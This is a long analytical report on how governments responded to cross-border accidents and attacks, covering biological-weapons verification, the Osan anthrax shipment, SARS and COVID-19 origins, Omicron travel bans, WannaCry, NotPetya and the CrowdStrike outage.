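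In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States adopted a more formal arrangement, the trilateral agreement. Each could visit the others' non-military biological sites, and visits to military sites would follow once the three had agreed on procedures. A British minister told the UK Parliament that teams had visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994. They found production halls built to withstand attack and chambers for testing germs in the air, neither of which a civilian plant would need.

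Russia insisted on visits in return. Its experts went to two Pfizer sites in the United States, but the company objected so strongly that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let them in. The reciprocal visits put both sides on an equal footing and turned an inquiry into Soviet cheating into an exchange of suspicions. Russia never opened its military sites, including Compound 19. The talks faded out, and a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996 went unanswered.

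Meanwhile a larger group of governments had started work in 1995 on a protocol to add the inspections the convention lacked. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims) reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states at the talks supported the chairman's draft in July 2001. The United States rejected it on 25 July, and the talks collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). The American negotiator said that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put defence and business secrets at risk. Pfizer's experience had helped to turn the drug industry against inspections.

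The American objection was partly reasonable, because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and the teams in Russia had seen suspicious buildings without finding conclusive proof. It was also convenient for a government with secret biodefence projects at the edge of what the convention allows. The press revealed these projects a few weeks later, and diplomats said that Washington had left them out of its annual declarations. The talks might have failed anyway, since several other governments were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the convention. But Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that in December the United States also proposed ending the negotiating group, and that the treaty's review conference broke up without a final declaration. A working group is again considering verification, and its mandate allows for legally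 binding measures, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

Apart from the outbreak reports, all these efforts aimed to find out who was making weapons, and none of them would have required anyone to check a filter.

### Live anthrax at Osan

Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, supplied other laboratories with anthrax spores that it had treated to kill them. The laboratories used the spores in research and training on detecting germ attacks. In May 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that some of the spores were alive and that one sample had gone to Osan Air Base, south of Seoul. Twenty-two American soldiers, airmen, civilian employees and contractors had used the sample in a training laboratory there. Doctors gave them preventive treatment, none fell ill, and staff destroyed the sample in bleach.

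The Pentagon published the number of recipients as it found more of them, although each new figure made the first announcement look worse. That announcement covered laboratories in nine states and the base at Osan, South Korea. By July the count was 86 laboratories in 20 states, Washington and seven foreign countries. The Defense Department's final count, which the CDC, the American public health agency, cites, was 194 recipients in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon official, called the shipment to Osan an "inexcusable mistake" and promised to consult South Korea before any similar shipment, according to HeraldK's *U.S. calls shipment of live anthrax sample 'inexcusable mistake'*.

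South Koreans were angry that live anthrax had entered the country without their government noticing. Shin Hyon-hee, a Korea Herald reporter, described protests by civic groups and calls to amend the agreement under which American troops are stationed in South Korea. The South Korean and US governments set up a joint working group in July, and it inspected the Osan laboratory on 6 August.

Its findings, published on 17 December, embarrassed the American command, which had said on 29 May that the test at Osan was the first in South Korea. *Allies agree to regulate bio samples* (Jun, 2015) reported that the command had brought anthrax samples to its Seoul base 15 times between 2009 and 2014, and called the May statement a lie. The command had also imported plague samples. The joint statement described all the earlier samples as inactivated, so they were probably not further accidents, although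 Dugway had believed that the sample it sent to Osan was inactivated too.

The allies also agreed that the American command would notify South Korea when it brings in such samples, even if they are supposed to be dead. The new rules are narrow and leave the agreement on the troops unchanged, but they close the gap that let the anthrax in unnoticed. They came seven months after the accident, much sooner than the outbreak reports on Sverdlovsk, which came in 1986, seven years after the leak.

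The law explains much of the difference. The convention permits defensive research, so the United States could admit to carelessness without admitting to a banned programme. The alliance also mattered, because South Korea's government relied on American troops for protection against North Korea, which had at least 13 kinds of biological weapon according to the joint statement. The government therefore had good reason to want the detection work to continue. The pressure for a harsher response came from South Korean citizens.

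North Korea had no such reason for restraint. In June 2015 its ambassador to the United Nations asked the Security Council to investigate the shipment, which he presented as proof that Washington was preparing a biological attack on his country. The Council did not take up the request. Chinese state media brought up the episode again years later, while Beijing was responding to questions about the origin of COVID-19 by accusing American military laboratories.

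## SARS and the disputed origin of COVID-19

Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with an infected animal or with a laboratory accident in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The pandemic would be a technological accident, like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, only if it began with a laboratory accident. Governments have been accusing each other since early 2020, long before anyone had good evidence of the cause. They were much more forgiving about SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a disease caused by a related coronavirus, even though Chinese officials hid the 2002–2003 outbreak for months.

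### What China hid in 2003

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. On 10 February 2003 WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people there in a week. The next day Chinese officials acknowledged 305 cases and five deaths, and soon afterwards said the outbreak was under control. On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong. He infected at least 16 people, some of whom carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

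Officials in the capital hid even more. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to two broadcasters that a single army hospital had 60, and Time magazine published his account. Meanwhile, hospitals moved patients to hide them from visiting WHO experts. On 20 April the government dismissed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, and raised the city's number of confirmed cases from 37 to 339.

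The epidemic was over by July, after infecting about 8,100 people in nearly 30 countries and killing 774. Gro Harlem Brundtland, who led WHO, publicly criticised China for not asking for help sooner, which was unusual for a director-general. But no government imposed sanctions over the concealment. On 29 April the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, met South-East Asian leaders in Bangkok, where they agreed to exchange information about the disease and he pledged 10 million yuan to a joint fund. The dismissals probably made this easier, since China's neighbours could blame the cover-up on officials who had already lost their jobs.

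The economic penalties fell on open and secretive governments alike. WHO advised travellers to postpone unnecessary trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, then to Beijing, and in late April to Toronto. Canada, which had reported its cases openly, protested until WHO lifted the advice about Toronto a week later.

### A duty to notify within 24 hours

China's silence did not break the International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on the spread of disease, which then required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments had been discussing a revision since 1995 without much urgency. SARS gave them a reason to finish, and they adopted new regulations in May 2005 that took effect in June 2007.

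The new regulations replaced the list of three diseases with a test that can cover an unknown virus, a chemical release or a laboratory escape. A government that learns of an unusual health event has to ask four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

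A government has up to 48 hours to make the assessment. If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing, so it can take three days and still comply. The last question is awkward because it makes the likelihood of punishment a reason to report.

The health regulations give governments less room to keep quiet than the 1986 nuclear convention does. WHO may use unofficial reports, including news stories and warnings from other countries, and ask the government concerned to confirm them. The government must begin to do so within 24 hours. If it refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO may share its information with other countries. But WHO cannot enter a country uninvited or fine anyone.

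WHO used this power at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 its staff in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked for details on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January with a report of 44 cases. Because WHO could act on unofficial reports, it had a first warning within days, compared with about three months for SARS. But other countries needed more than a first warning, and China did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The first complete genome appeared on 11 January, when the virologist Zhang Yongzhen allowed a colleague abroad to publish it. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification".

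### The laboratory infections of 2003 and 2004

SARS returned several times after the epidemic ended, and in three places it came from a laboratory. In September 2003 a student in Singapore caught it while he was working on West Nile virus. An international review found that the SARS virus, which the laboratory also grew, had contaminated his samples. In December a military scientist in Taipei infected himself while cleaning up spilled waste and flew to Singapore for a conference before he fell ill. Singapore quarantined about 70 people he had met. Neither man infected anyone else.

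Beijing's outbreak, in spring 2004, was worse. Two researchers at the National Institute of Virology caught SARS. One of them, a student, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. There were nine cases in all. Staff had apparently taken the virus out of the secure laboratory after a treatment that was supposed to kill it but didn't. The US Army later made a similar mistake with anthrax. The authorities in Beijing quarantined hundreds of people and punished the institute's leaders.

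No government demanded compensation from another or accused it of recklessness, partly because nobody abroad caught the disease. Singapore might have reacted differently if the scientist from Taipei had infected people at a conference. But other reasons for the calm response would also apply to a larger accident. Each patient worked in a laboratory that handled the virus, so nobody disputed the source. The authorities announced the infections soon after tests pointed to SARS. Research on the virus was legal and many countries were doing it, so admitting an infection revealed nothing worse than carelessness. Singapore was also poorly placed to criticize Taipei's laboratory safety three months after its own accident.

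The joint safety measures were modest and voluntary, with no inspections. WHO published advice on handling the virus and sent experts to Singapore and Beijing, and in May 2005 its member states passed a resolution urging governments to review the safety of their laboratories.

### Two explanations for COVID-19

In its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, a panel of 27 experts, weighed explanations for the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19. The panel concentrated on spillover from animals to people and on a research accident. It found no new support for the Chinese government's preferred explanation, that the virus arrived from abroad on frozen food.

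The case for spillover rests mainly on the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. About a third of the 174 earliest known patients had a link to the market, and an unexpectedly large share of patients lived nearby, even among those with no known link to it. In early 2020 Chinese investigators found the virus in 73 of 923 samples from the market's surfaces and drains. Some of the samples from stalls that sold wildlife also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch and pass on the virus. The viruses from early patients fall into two slightly different lineages, and one team of geneticists argues that two separate jumps from animals explain this best. Others think one lineage could have evolved from the other in people.

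This evidence has a serious weakness, because doctors were looking for the disease at the market. An early definition of a suspected case let a link to the market stand in for one of the symptoms, so doctors may have missed patients elsewhere. Investigators tested 457 animals in and around the market, and all were negative. No one has found an infected animal from before the outbreak, traced the virus to a farm, or published tests of the farms that supplied the Huanan market. After SARS, by contrast, scientists detected the virus in 14 of 18 animals swabbed at a market in Guangdong.

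One argument for a laboratory origin is that COVID-19 was first detected in Wuhan, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses. For years the institute had held a sample of RaTG13, one of the closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2, but the two genomes are only about 96% identical, too different for one to have come directly from the other. SARS-CoV-2 also has a furin cleavage site that none of its known close relatives has. This short segment of the spike protein helps the virus enter human cells. In 2018 the institute and American partners applied for a US military grant to study, among other things, the effect of adding such sites to bat coronaviruses. The agency rejected the application, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead. Similar sites have evolved naturally in other coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS.

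American intelligence agencies reported in 2023 that they had no direct evidence of an accident at the institute or of the virus in any Wuhan laboratory before the pandemic. This finding offers limited reassurance, because the advisory group never received the institute's staff health records, safety audits or inventories, and no outsider has independently inspected its work.

The published evidence supports spillover better than a laboratory accident. The advisory group agreed, but said it could neither confirm nor exclude an accident. China's secrecy is weak evidence for either explanation, because the government has withheld details of the animals at the market and 508 genetic sequences from early patients as well as laboratory records. An illegal trade in live wildlife would also be embarrassing.

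### What governments have concluded

| Who | When | Conclusion | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four US agencies and the National Intelligence Council | 2021, 2023 | Natural exposure to an animal | Low confidence |
| FBI | 2021 | Laboratory incident | Moderate confidence |
| US Department of Energy | 2023 | Laboratory incident | Low confidence |
| CIA | January 2025 | Research-related origin more likely | Low confidence |
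| BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service | 2020, in the press in 2025 | Laboratory accident | 80 to 95% likely |
| Chinese government | April 2025 | Frozen goods from abroad | Stated as fact |
| WHO's advisory group | June 2025 | Spillover best supported, accident not excluded | No figure |
| White House and US intelligence director | 2025, 2026 | Laboratory leak | Stated as fact |

"Low confidence" describes the quality of the evidence, so an agency can think a leak more likely than not while admitting that its evidence is weak. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it changed its assessment after reanalysing old intelligence, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. The timing looks political, since a new director who favoured the laboratory explanation released the assessment two days after taking office. But Joe Biden's administration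 had ordered the review, so the change was not made simply to please the new president.

The German figure is the most striking and among the hardest to check. *COVID pandemic likely unleashed by lab mishap* (Jones, 2025) cites newspaper reports that the BND relied on public material and on an intelligence operation that pointed to risky experiments and breaches of safety rules in Wuhan. The German government hasn't published the underlying evidence, and the United States refused WHO's requests for its own. China is therefore not the only government that withheld information the advisory group wanted.

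By 2025 American officials were presenting a laboratory leak as fact, as in the White House's *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19* (2025). In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, released nearly 400 pages of files, including a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It found that the Wuhan institute had everything an accidental release would have required. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* notes that the same analysts gave equal weight to an engineered virus that leaked, a natural virus that leaked and natural emergence. The group has spent years suing for such records and takes the laboratory explanation seriously, which gives its caution some credibility.

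Gabbard's office, the ODNI, announced the files under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci led the American institute that had helped fund coronavirus research in Wuhan, and Gabbard accused him of manipulating intelligence assessments. The legal website Lawfare answered that the documents show him attending a meeting, receiving a briefing and suggesting scientists to consult. In this dispute, an accusation against a foreign laboratory has become a way to attack an American official. More files are still secret. In *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, Kamb (2026) reported that a retired CIA officer disputes the government's claim that it cannot release them.

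### Accusations, barley and the joint study

Governments were blaming each other well before any of these assessments. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, suggested that the US Army had brought the disease to Wuhan, where soldiers had taken part in an international military competition the previous October. President Donald Trump called it the "Chinese virus", and his secretary of state claimed in May to have seen enormous evidence that it came from the Wuhan laboratory. American intelligence agencies had not reached that conclusion by then. Missouri sued China in April 2020, and in March 2025 a federal judge awarded the state about $24 billion. The award covered only China's hoarding of protective equipment, because an appeals court had ruled that American law did not allow claims about the virus's origin or spread.

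Australia's experience shows the risk of asking for an investigation. In April 2020 its foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent inquiry. Within days the Chinese ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and imposed duties of about 80% on barley. Over the following months it also restricted imports of Australian wine, coal, timber and lobster. China had opened its investigation of barley prices in 2018, so that dispute predated the call for an inquiry. But in November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances that included the call. China lifted the barley duties in 2023 and the last major restrictions at the end of 2024.

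In May 2020, China backed a resolution at the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, that asked WHO to identify the source of the virus. China was more willing to accept an inquiry whose terms it could negotiate than the one Australia had proposed. WHO and China settled those terms in July 2020, and foreign and Chinese scientists worked together in Wuhan early the next year. They called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Laboratory staff had assured them orally that they followed proper procedures, but the team inspected nothing to confirm this. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the day their report came out that the laboratory question needed more work, and 14 governments complained about the lack of original data. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team, later said that the Chinese scientists had agreed to mention the laboratory only if the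 report recommended no further study of it.

China still treats that verdict as final. Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, cited it in January 2025 to reject the CIA's assessment, according to CBS News. Joint authorship was a weakness in this case because the scientists in Wuhan depended on analyses that Chinese institutions had already done. After the Songhua spill, by contrast, China and Russia had split their water samples.

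Tedros proposed audits of the laboratories in July 2021, and a Chinese vice-minister rejected the plan as arrogance towards science. WHO then set up its advisory group, which met 52 times up to June 2025. China CDC, the national disease control agency, had collected the market samples in January 2020 but did not release the genetic data pointing to raccoon dogs until 2023. WHO asked for staff health records and audits but did not get them, and China proposed investigating laboratories in other countries instead. The advisory group's members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked it to leave their names off the final assessment, and another member resigned two weeks before publication. When the assessment was published, Tedros said that all hypotheses "must remain on the table".

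American penalties against China over the pandemic's origin have been fairly narrow. In 2023 the US health department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years because it had not handed over its laboratory records. In January 2025 Senator Tom Cotton urged the US government to "make China pay", but it has brought no formal claim.

### What Omicron cost southern Africa

South Africa did almost exactly what the health regulations call for. Its scientists noticed an unusual coronavirus variant in November 2021. The country told WHO on the 24th and announced the variant publicly the next day. Britain announced restrictions on flights from six southern African countries within hours. By 28 November, 56 countries had travel measures in place against the variant, which WHO had named Omicron, and the United States soon barred most foreigners who had been in any of eight African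 countries. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant. The Netherlands faced far fewer travel bans. Britain took the African countries off its list in mid-December, and the United States lifted its ban at the end of the month. By then South African tour operators had lost much of their peak season. A survey by their trade association put cancelled bookings in the first two days at about a billion rand (some $60 million).

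Mexico had suffered similarly in 2009, after it reported the H1N1 influenza that became a pandemic. Dunia Rassy and Richard Smith estimated that it lost almost a million foreign visitors and about $2.8 billion over five months. Travellers' own fear would have caused a good part of these losses whatever governments did. Several countries also banned Mexican pork, although people don't catch influenza by eating it.

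Governments adopt such barriers readily partly because the benefits are domestic. In a separate 2017 study, Worsnop statistically compared which countries restricted trade or travel during the H1N1 pandemic and how quickly they did so. Democracies with weak health systems were the most likely to impose barriers, and they imposed them faster. She argues that their leaders feared voters' anger and needed to be seen to act. The data cover a single pandemic, but the result fits the suspicion that governments punish foreign accidents more in response to public pressure than to evidence.

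States behaved in much the same way during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. WHO advised against general travel bans, but Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare found that 58 countries, about three in ten, had gone beyond this advice, and 43 of those had barred foreigners who had recently been in an affected country. In her work on Ebola, Worsnop argues that WHO's declaration of an international emergency can itself prompt barriers, which gives the country with the outbreak a reason to resist the declaration too.

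The regulations limit such measures. They must rest on scientific evidence, they may not be stricter than a reasonable alternative, and a government that significantly interferes with travel must explain itself to WHO within 48 hours. Nobody enforces these rules, and governments that impose bans have a reasonable argument for them. Using a computer model, a team led by Matteo Chinazzi estimated that China's closure of Wuhan in January 2020 cut the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February, though it delayed the epidemic inside China by only three to five days. Omicron had already reached Europe when governments banned travel from southern Africa, so those bans could have delayed its spread much less.

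South Africa kept reporting new variants after the Omicron travel bans, and its scientists announced two more the following spring. They work in the open and share sequences with colleagues abroad, so concealment would have been difficult and out of character. A health ministry with one government laboratory could more easily conclude from the bans that it should not report.

### What governments agreed afterwards

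The Option Space lists clear attribution among the conditions that help a disaster lead to an international agreement. COVID-19 led to two agreements without it. Governments could prepare for the next pandemic without deciding how the last one began, much as negotiators in 1986 could write a duty to warn of nuclear accidents before they understood the Chernobyl reactor.

In June 2024 WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations. The amendments created a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency", promised more help to poorer countries and set up a committee to oversee implementation. The 24-hour reporting duty did not change, and WHO gained no right to inspect. The United States had proposed in 2022 that WHO should be able to act on unofficial reports without first consulting the country concerned, but the final text did not include this. In July 2025 the United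 States rejected all the amendments, which took effect for most other countries that September.

The second agreement is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty that WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025. It includes provisions for governments to watch for diseases in animals and reduce the risk of laboratory accidents. Its most contested part is an exchange called pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produce in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation.

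The PABS bargain responds to a real grievance. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because companies abroad could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 governments agreed a similar exchange for influenza, and countries have continued to share samples. The meningitis study by Laxminarayan and colleagues also found that reporting increased once it brought subsidised vaccine. But PABS would not have helped South Africa's hotels, because it rewards a country for sharing a virus and does not address the travel bans that can follow the announcement.

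Negotiators left the details of PABS to an annex, which countries must adopt before they can ratify the treaty. They missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. That June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged leaders to finish the annex. In September delegates were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reported that the talks were calm but ended without consensus, and that several delegations saw no reason to rush. One of the treaty's architects did see a reason to rush, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). In November Anne-Claire Amprou, a French ambassador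 who had helped lead the original negotiations, rejoined the leadership of the talks, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). The new target is the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). After that, 60 countries must ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

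The United States will probably not join the WHO Pandemic Agreement. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from WHO and gave WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic as the first reason. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. China remains a member and voted for the agreement, which does not require it to open its laboratories in Wuhan.

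## WannaCry, NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

Governments have not settled where COVID-19 came from, but allies have often agreed within months on who released a malicious program, although the accused state usually denies it. The best-known examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in May and June 2017. Somebody released both on purpose, whereas the July 2024 outage was an accident in which CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers.

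| | WannaCry | NotPetya | CrowdStrike outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Began** | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 19 July 2024 |
| **Computers** | More than 300,000 | No reliable count | About 8.5 million |
| **Countries** | About 150 | About 65 | Worldwide, but few effects in China and Russia |
| **Estimated cost** | Hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion | About $10 billion | $5.4 billion for the largest American companies alone |
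| **Blamed** | North Korea, and partly the United States | Russia | The company |
| **Joint safety measures in response** | None | None | None |

The cost figures are rough and measure different things. The highest WannaCry figure comes from a firm that models cyber risk, the NotPetya figure from a White House official, and the CrowdStrike figure from an insurer that counted only Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. But NotPetya almost certainly did the most harm per computer, because it destroyed data permanently, while the CrowdStrike crash left data intact.

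### WannaCry and the stolen exploit

WannaCry encrypted the files on a computer and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything. It spread through a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files over a network. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had found this flaw years earlier and written an exploit, a tool that uses the flaw to get into a computer. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of the exploit, named EternalBlue, and published it in April 2017.

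Kaspersky, a Russian security company, counted the most infections in Russia, Ukraine, India and Taiwan. In England the worm disrupted at least 81 of the public health service's 236 trusts, and some turned patients away. The disruption cost about £92 million. Renault halted production at several sites, and Russia's interior ministry and the Chinese oil company PetroChina were also hit. After about seven hours Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the worm more or less by luck. He noticed that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address and registered it. The program turned out to shut itself down whenever the address answered, so his registration protected computers in every country.

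Within days of the WannaCry attack, some of the blame fell on Washington. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the loss of EternalBlue to the theft of some of the American military's Tomahawk missiles. Vladimir Putin held American intelligence services responsible, and China's state press said the United States should accept part of the blame. Russia and China both had many victims, so their complaints were not purely opportunistic.

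The critics were right that the NSA left hospitals and ministries exposed, including American ones, for as long as it kept the flaw secret. Defenders of the practice answer that such exploits produce valuable intelligence, and that a free patch was available for eight weeks before WannaCry appeared. Microsoft released that patch in March 2017, a month before the leak, reportedly because the NSA had discovered the theft and warned the company. The private warning probably did more for foreign users than a formal notice to their governments would have, and the United States could give it without admitting that the exploit was its own. But the NSA gave the warning only after it had lost control of EternalBlue.

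The International Law Commission's example of stored explosives fits the NSA much better than it fits WannaCry's makers. Nobody in Washington chose to attack hospitals, but the agency failed to guard something dangerous. No government brought a claim over this failure. In November 2017 the White House published the rules by which American agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. A bill to have an independent board review those decisions did not become law. Foreign governments took no part in either effort.

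### NotPetya's spread from Ukraine

Most Ukrainian companies that filed taxes electronically used an accounting program called M.E.Doc. On 27 June 2017, the day before a Ukrainian national holiday, attackers used the program's update system to install NotPetya on its customers' computers. Although NotPetya demanded a ransom, its real purpose was destruction. The code that victims had to quote when they paid was random, so nobody could have unlocked their files.

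NotPetya also used EternalBlue, along with passwords it collected from infected computers. It spread through companies' internal networks rather than searching the internet at random for new victims as WannaCry did, so one Ukrainian office could infect a multinational's headquarters. In Ukraine it struck ministries, banks, the Kyiv metro and energy companies. The automatic radiation monitors at Chernobyl went offline, and staff had to take readings by hand. Abroad, the Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers and lost up to $300 million. The American drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx lost more. In Russia, the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz reported attacks.

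NotPetya's makers seem to have been aiming at Ukraine, since they spread it through Ukrainian tax software and used a program that stayed inside connected networks. But they must have known that foreign companies also pay Ukrainian taxes, so they were at best indifferent to the damage elsewhere. The Russian victims are weak evidence of anyone's innocence, because the worm spread without distinguishing Russian offices from foreign ones.

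### How governments name an attacker

To attribute an attack, investigators start with the evidence the attackers leave behind. Three days after WannaCry appeared, a Google researcher pointed out that an early version shared code with older programs that security companies had linked to a North Korean group. The FBI found that the computer used to prepare the ransom notes had Korean fonts and a clock set to Korean time. Attackers can fake all of these clues. In February 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program that contained a forged trace of the same North Korean group. American prosecutors later charged officers of a Russian military intelligence unit with that attack, and held the same unit responsible for NotPetya.

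Governments therefore add evidence that outsiders cannot get, such as intercepted messages and agents' reports. They decide how confident they are, show some of the material to allies and ask them to make statements at about the same time. The United States formally named North Korea on 18 December 2017, seven months after the outbreak, with support from Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. On 15 February 2018 Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and the United States, Denmark, Canada, Australia and others did the same that day or soon afterwards. A group of accusers is harder to dismiss or punish than one, but it adds less proof than it seems to because some members rely on a partner's intelligence. Russia called the accusation groundless and noted that Russian companies were among the victims. North Korea also denied responsibility.

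Penalties for WannaCry and NotPetya came slowly. The United States imposed sanctions on Russian military intelligence in March 2018, partly over NotPetya. In September 2018 it charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over WannaCry and earlier hacks. The European Union's first sanctions for cyberattacks, in July 2020, covered both cases, and American prosecutors charged six Russian officers that October. The charges against Park are the most useful to an outsider because an FBI agent traces, over 179 pages, the email accounts that connected the attacks. But no court has tested the evidence, since North Korea and Russia do not hand over suspects.

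The case that any of this deterred Russia is weak. The Russian unit kept attacking Ukraine's power grid and other targets. But no government has released anything like NotPetya since, and Microsoft reported in June 2022 that Russia had been careful to confine its destructive programs to particular networks in Ukraine. Fear of more sanctions may explain some of this restraint, but Russia also had practical reasons for it, such as its own losses in 2017.

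The clearer effects are on how states attribute attacks. Hackers disabled a satellite network on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote connection. Western governments blamed Russia less than three months later. Small states now make public attributions too. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript of a July 2026 meeting, Tonga describes making one jointly with Australia and New Zealand after an attack on its health system.

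Attribution also complicated insurance claims for some victims. Merck's insurers refused to pay for NotPetya because its policies excluded warlike acts, an argument that became easier to make once governments had blamed the Russian military. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, but insurers then rewrote their policies. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required its members to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from dedicated cyber policies. After another attack like NotPetya, a company could lose its insurance payment because a government has officially accused a foreign state.

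### The faulty CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for intruders from inside the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company sends it frequent small updates that describe new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024 one of these updates made the software try to read a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had received it crashed again each time they restarted, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

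Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, hospitals postponed operations and some television channels went off the air. CrowdStrike's chief executive announced within hours that the cause was a defect, not an attack, and governments accepted this. British and Australian officials held emergency meetings about keeping services running. None of them accused the United States. Malaysia's government came closest to making a claim when its digital minister asked CrowdStrike and Microsoft to consider compensating affected companies. The airline Delta, which lost about $500 million, sued CrowdStrike in an American court.

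The quick admission explains much of this calm. CrowdStrike had no secret weapon or illegal programme to protect, and any specialist with an affected computer could check its explanation by examining the file. American companies were also among the worst hit, so it would have been hard to present the outage as harm done by America to foreigners. There was one small transatlantic dispute. A Microsoft spokesman said a 2009 agreement with the European Commission required the company to give outside security firms the same deep access to Windows as its own products. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to adapt its systems and had never raised a security concern about the matter.

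National cyber agencies passed on the repair instructions and warned about criminals posing as CrowdStrike support staff. The lasting changes came from companies. CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over them. Microsoft invited security firms and officials from the United States and Europe to a meeting that September, then began work on letting security products run outside the kernel. States made no agreement, set no standard and opened no joint investigation in response, so the outage is an example of an accident that led to neither blame nor joint measures.

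China and Russia treated the outage as an argument for home-grown software. Few organisations in either country used Falcon, and Chinese airlines and banks kept working. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, remarked on the irony of countries that talk constantly about security while neglecting it. The Chinese security company 360 promoted its own products, and Russia's digital ministry said the outage showed the importance of replacing foreign programs in critical infrastructure. Both governments had pursued this policy for years. The United States was also restricting foreign software. A month before the outage, it had banned sales of Kaspersky's software because it feared Russian influence over the company. In January 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms.

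The argument is half right. The outage showed how dangerous it is for airlines, banks and hospitals to rely on one supplier, and a country with different suppliers escaped. But the supplier's nationality had nothing to do with the mistake. A Chinese company that protected most of China's airlines could ground them all with an equally bad update. Separate software also gives countries less reason to investigate each other's failures. After Fukushima, several governments had reason to investigate the accident because they ran similar reactors.

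### Response teams

The most routine cooperation takes place between computer emergency response teams, the specialists who handle attacks and failures for a country, company or university. The teams began after something close to an accident in November 1988, when a Cornell University student released a worm that copied itself much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. The US Defense Department funded the first team within weeks. Another worm the next year showed that teams in different countries had trouble reaching each other, and in 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has hundreds of members.

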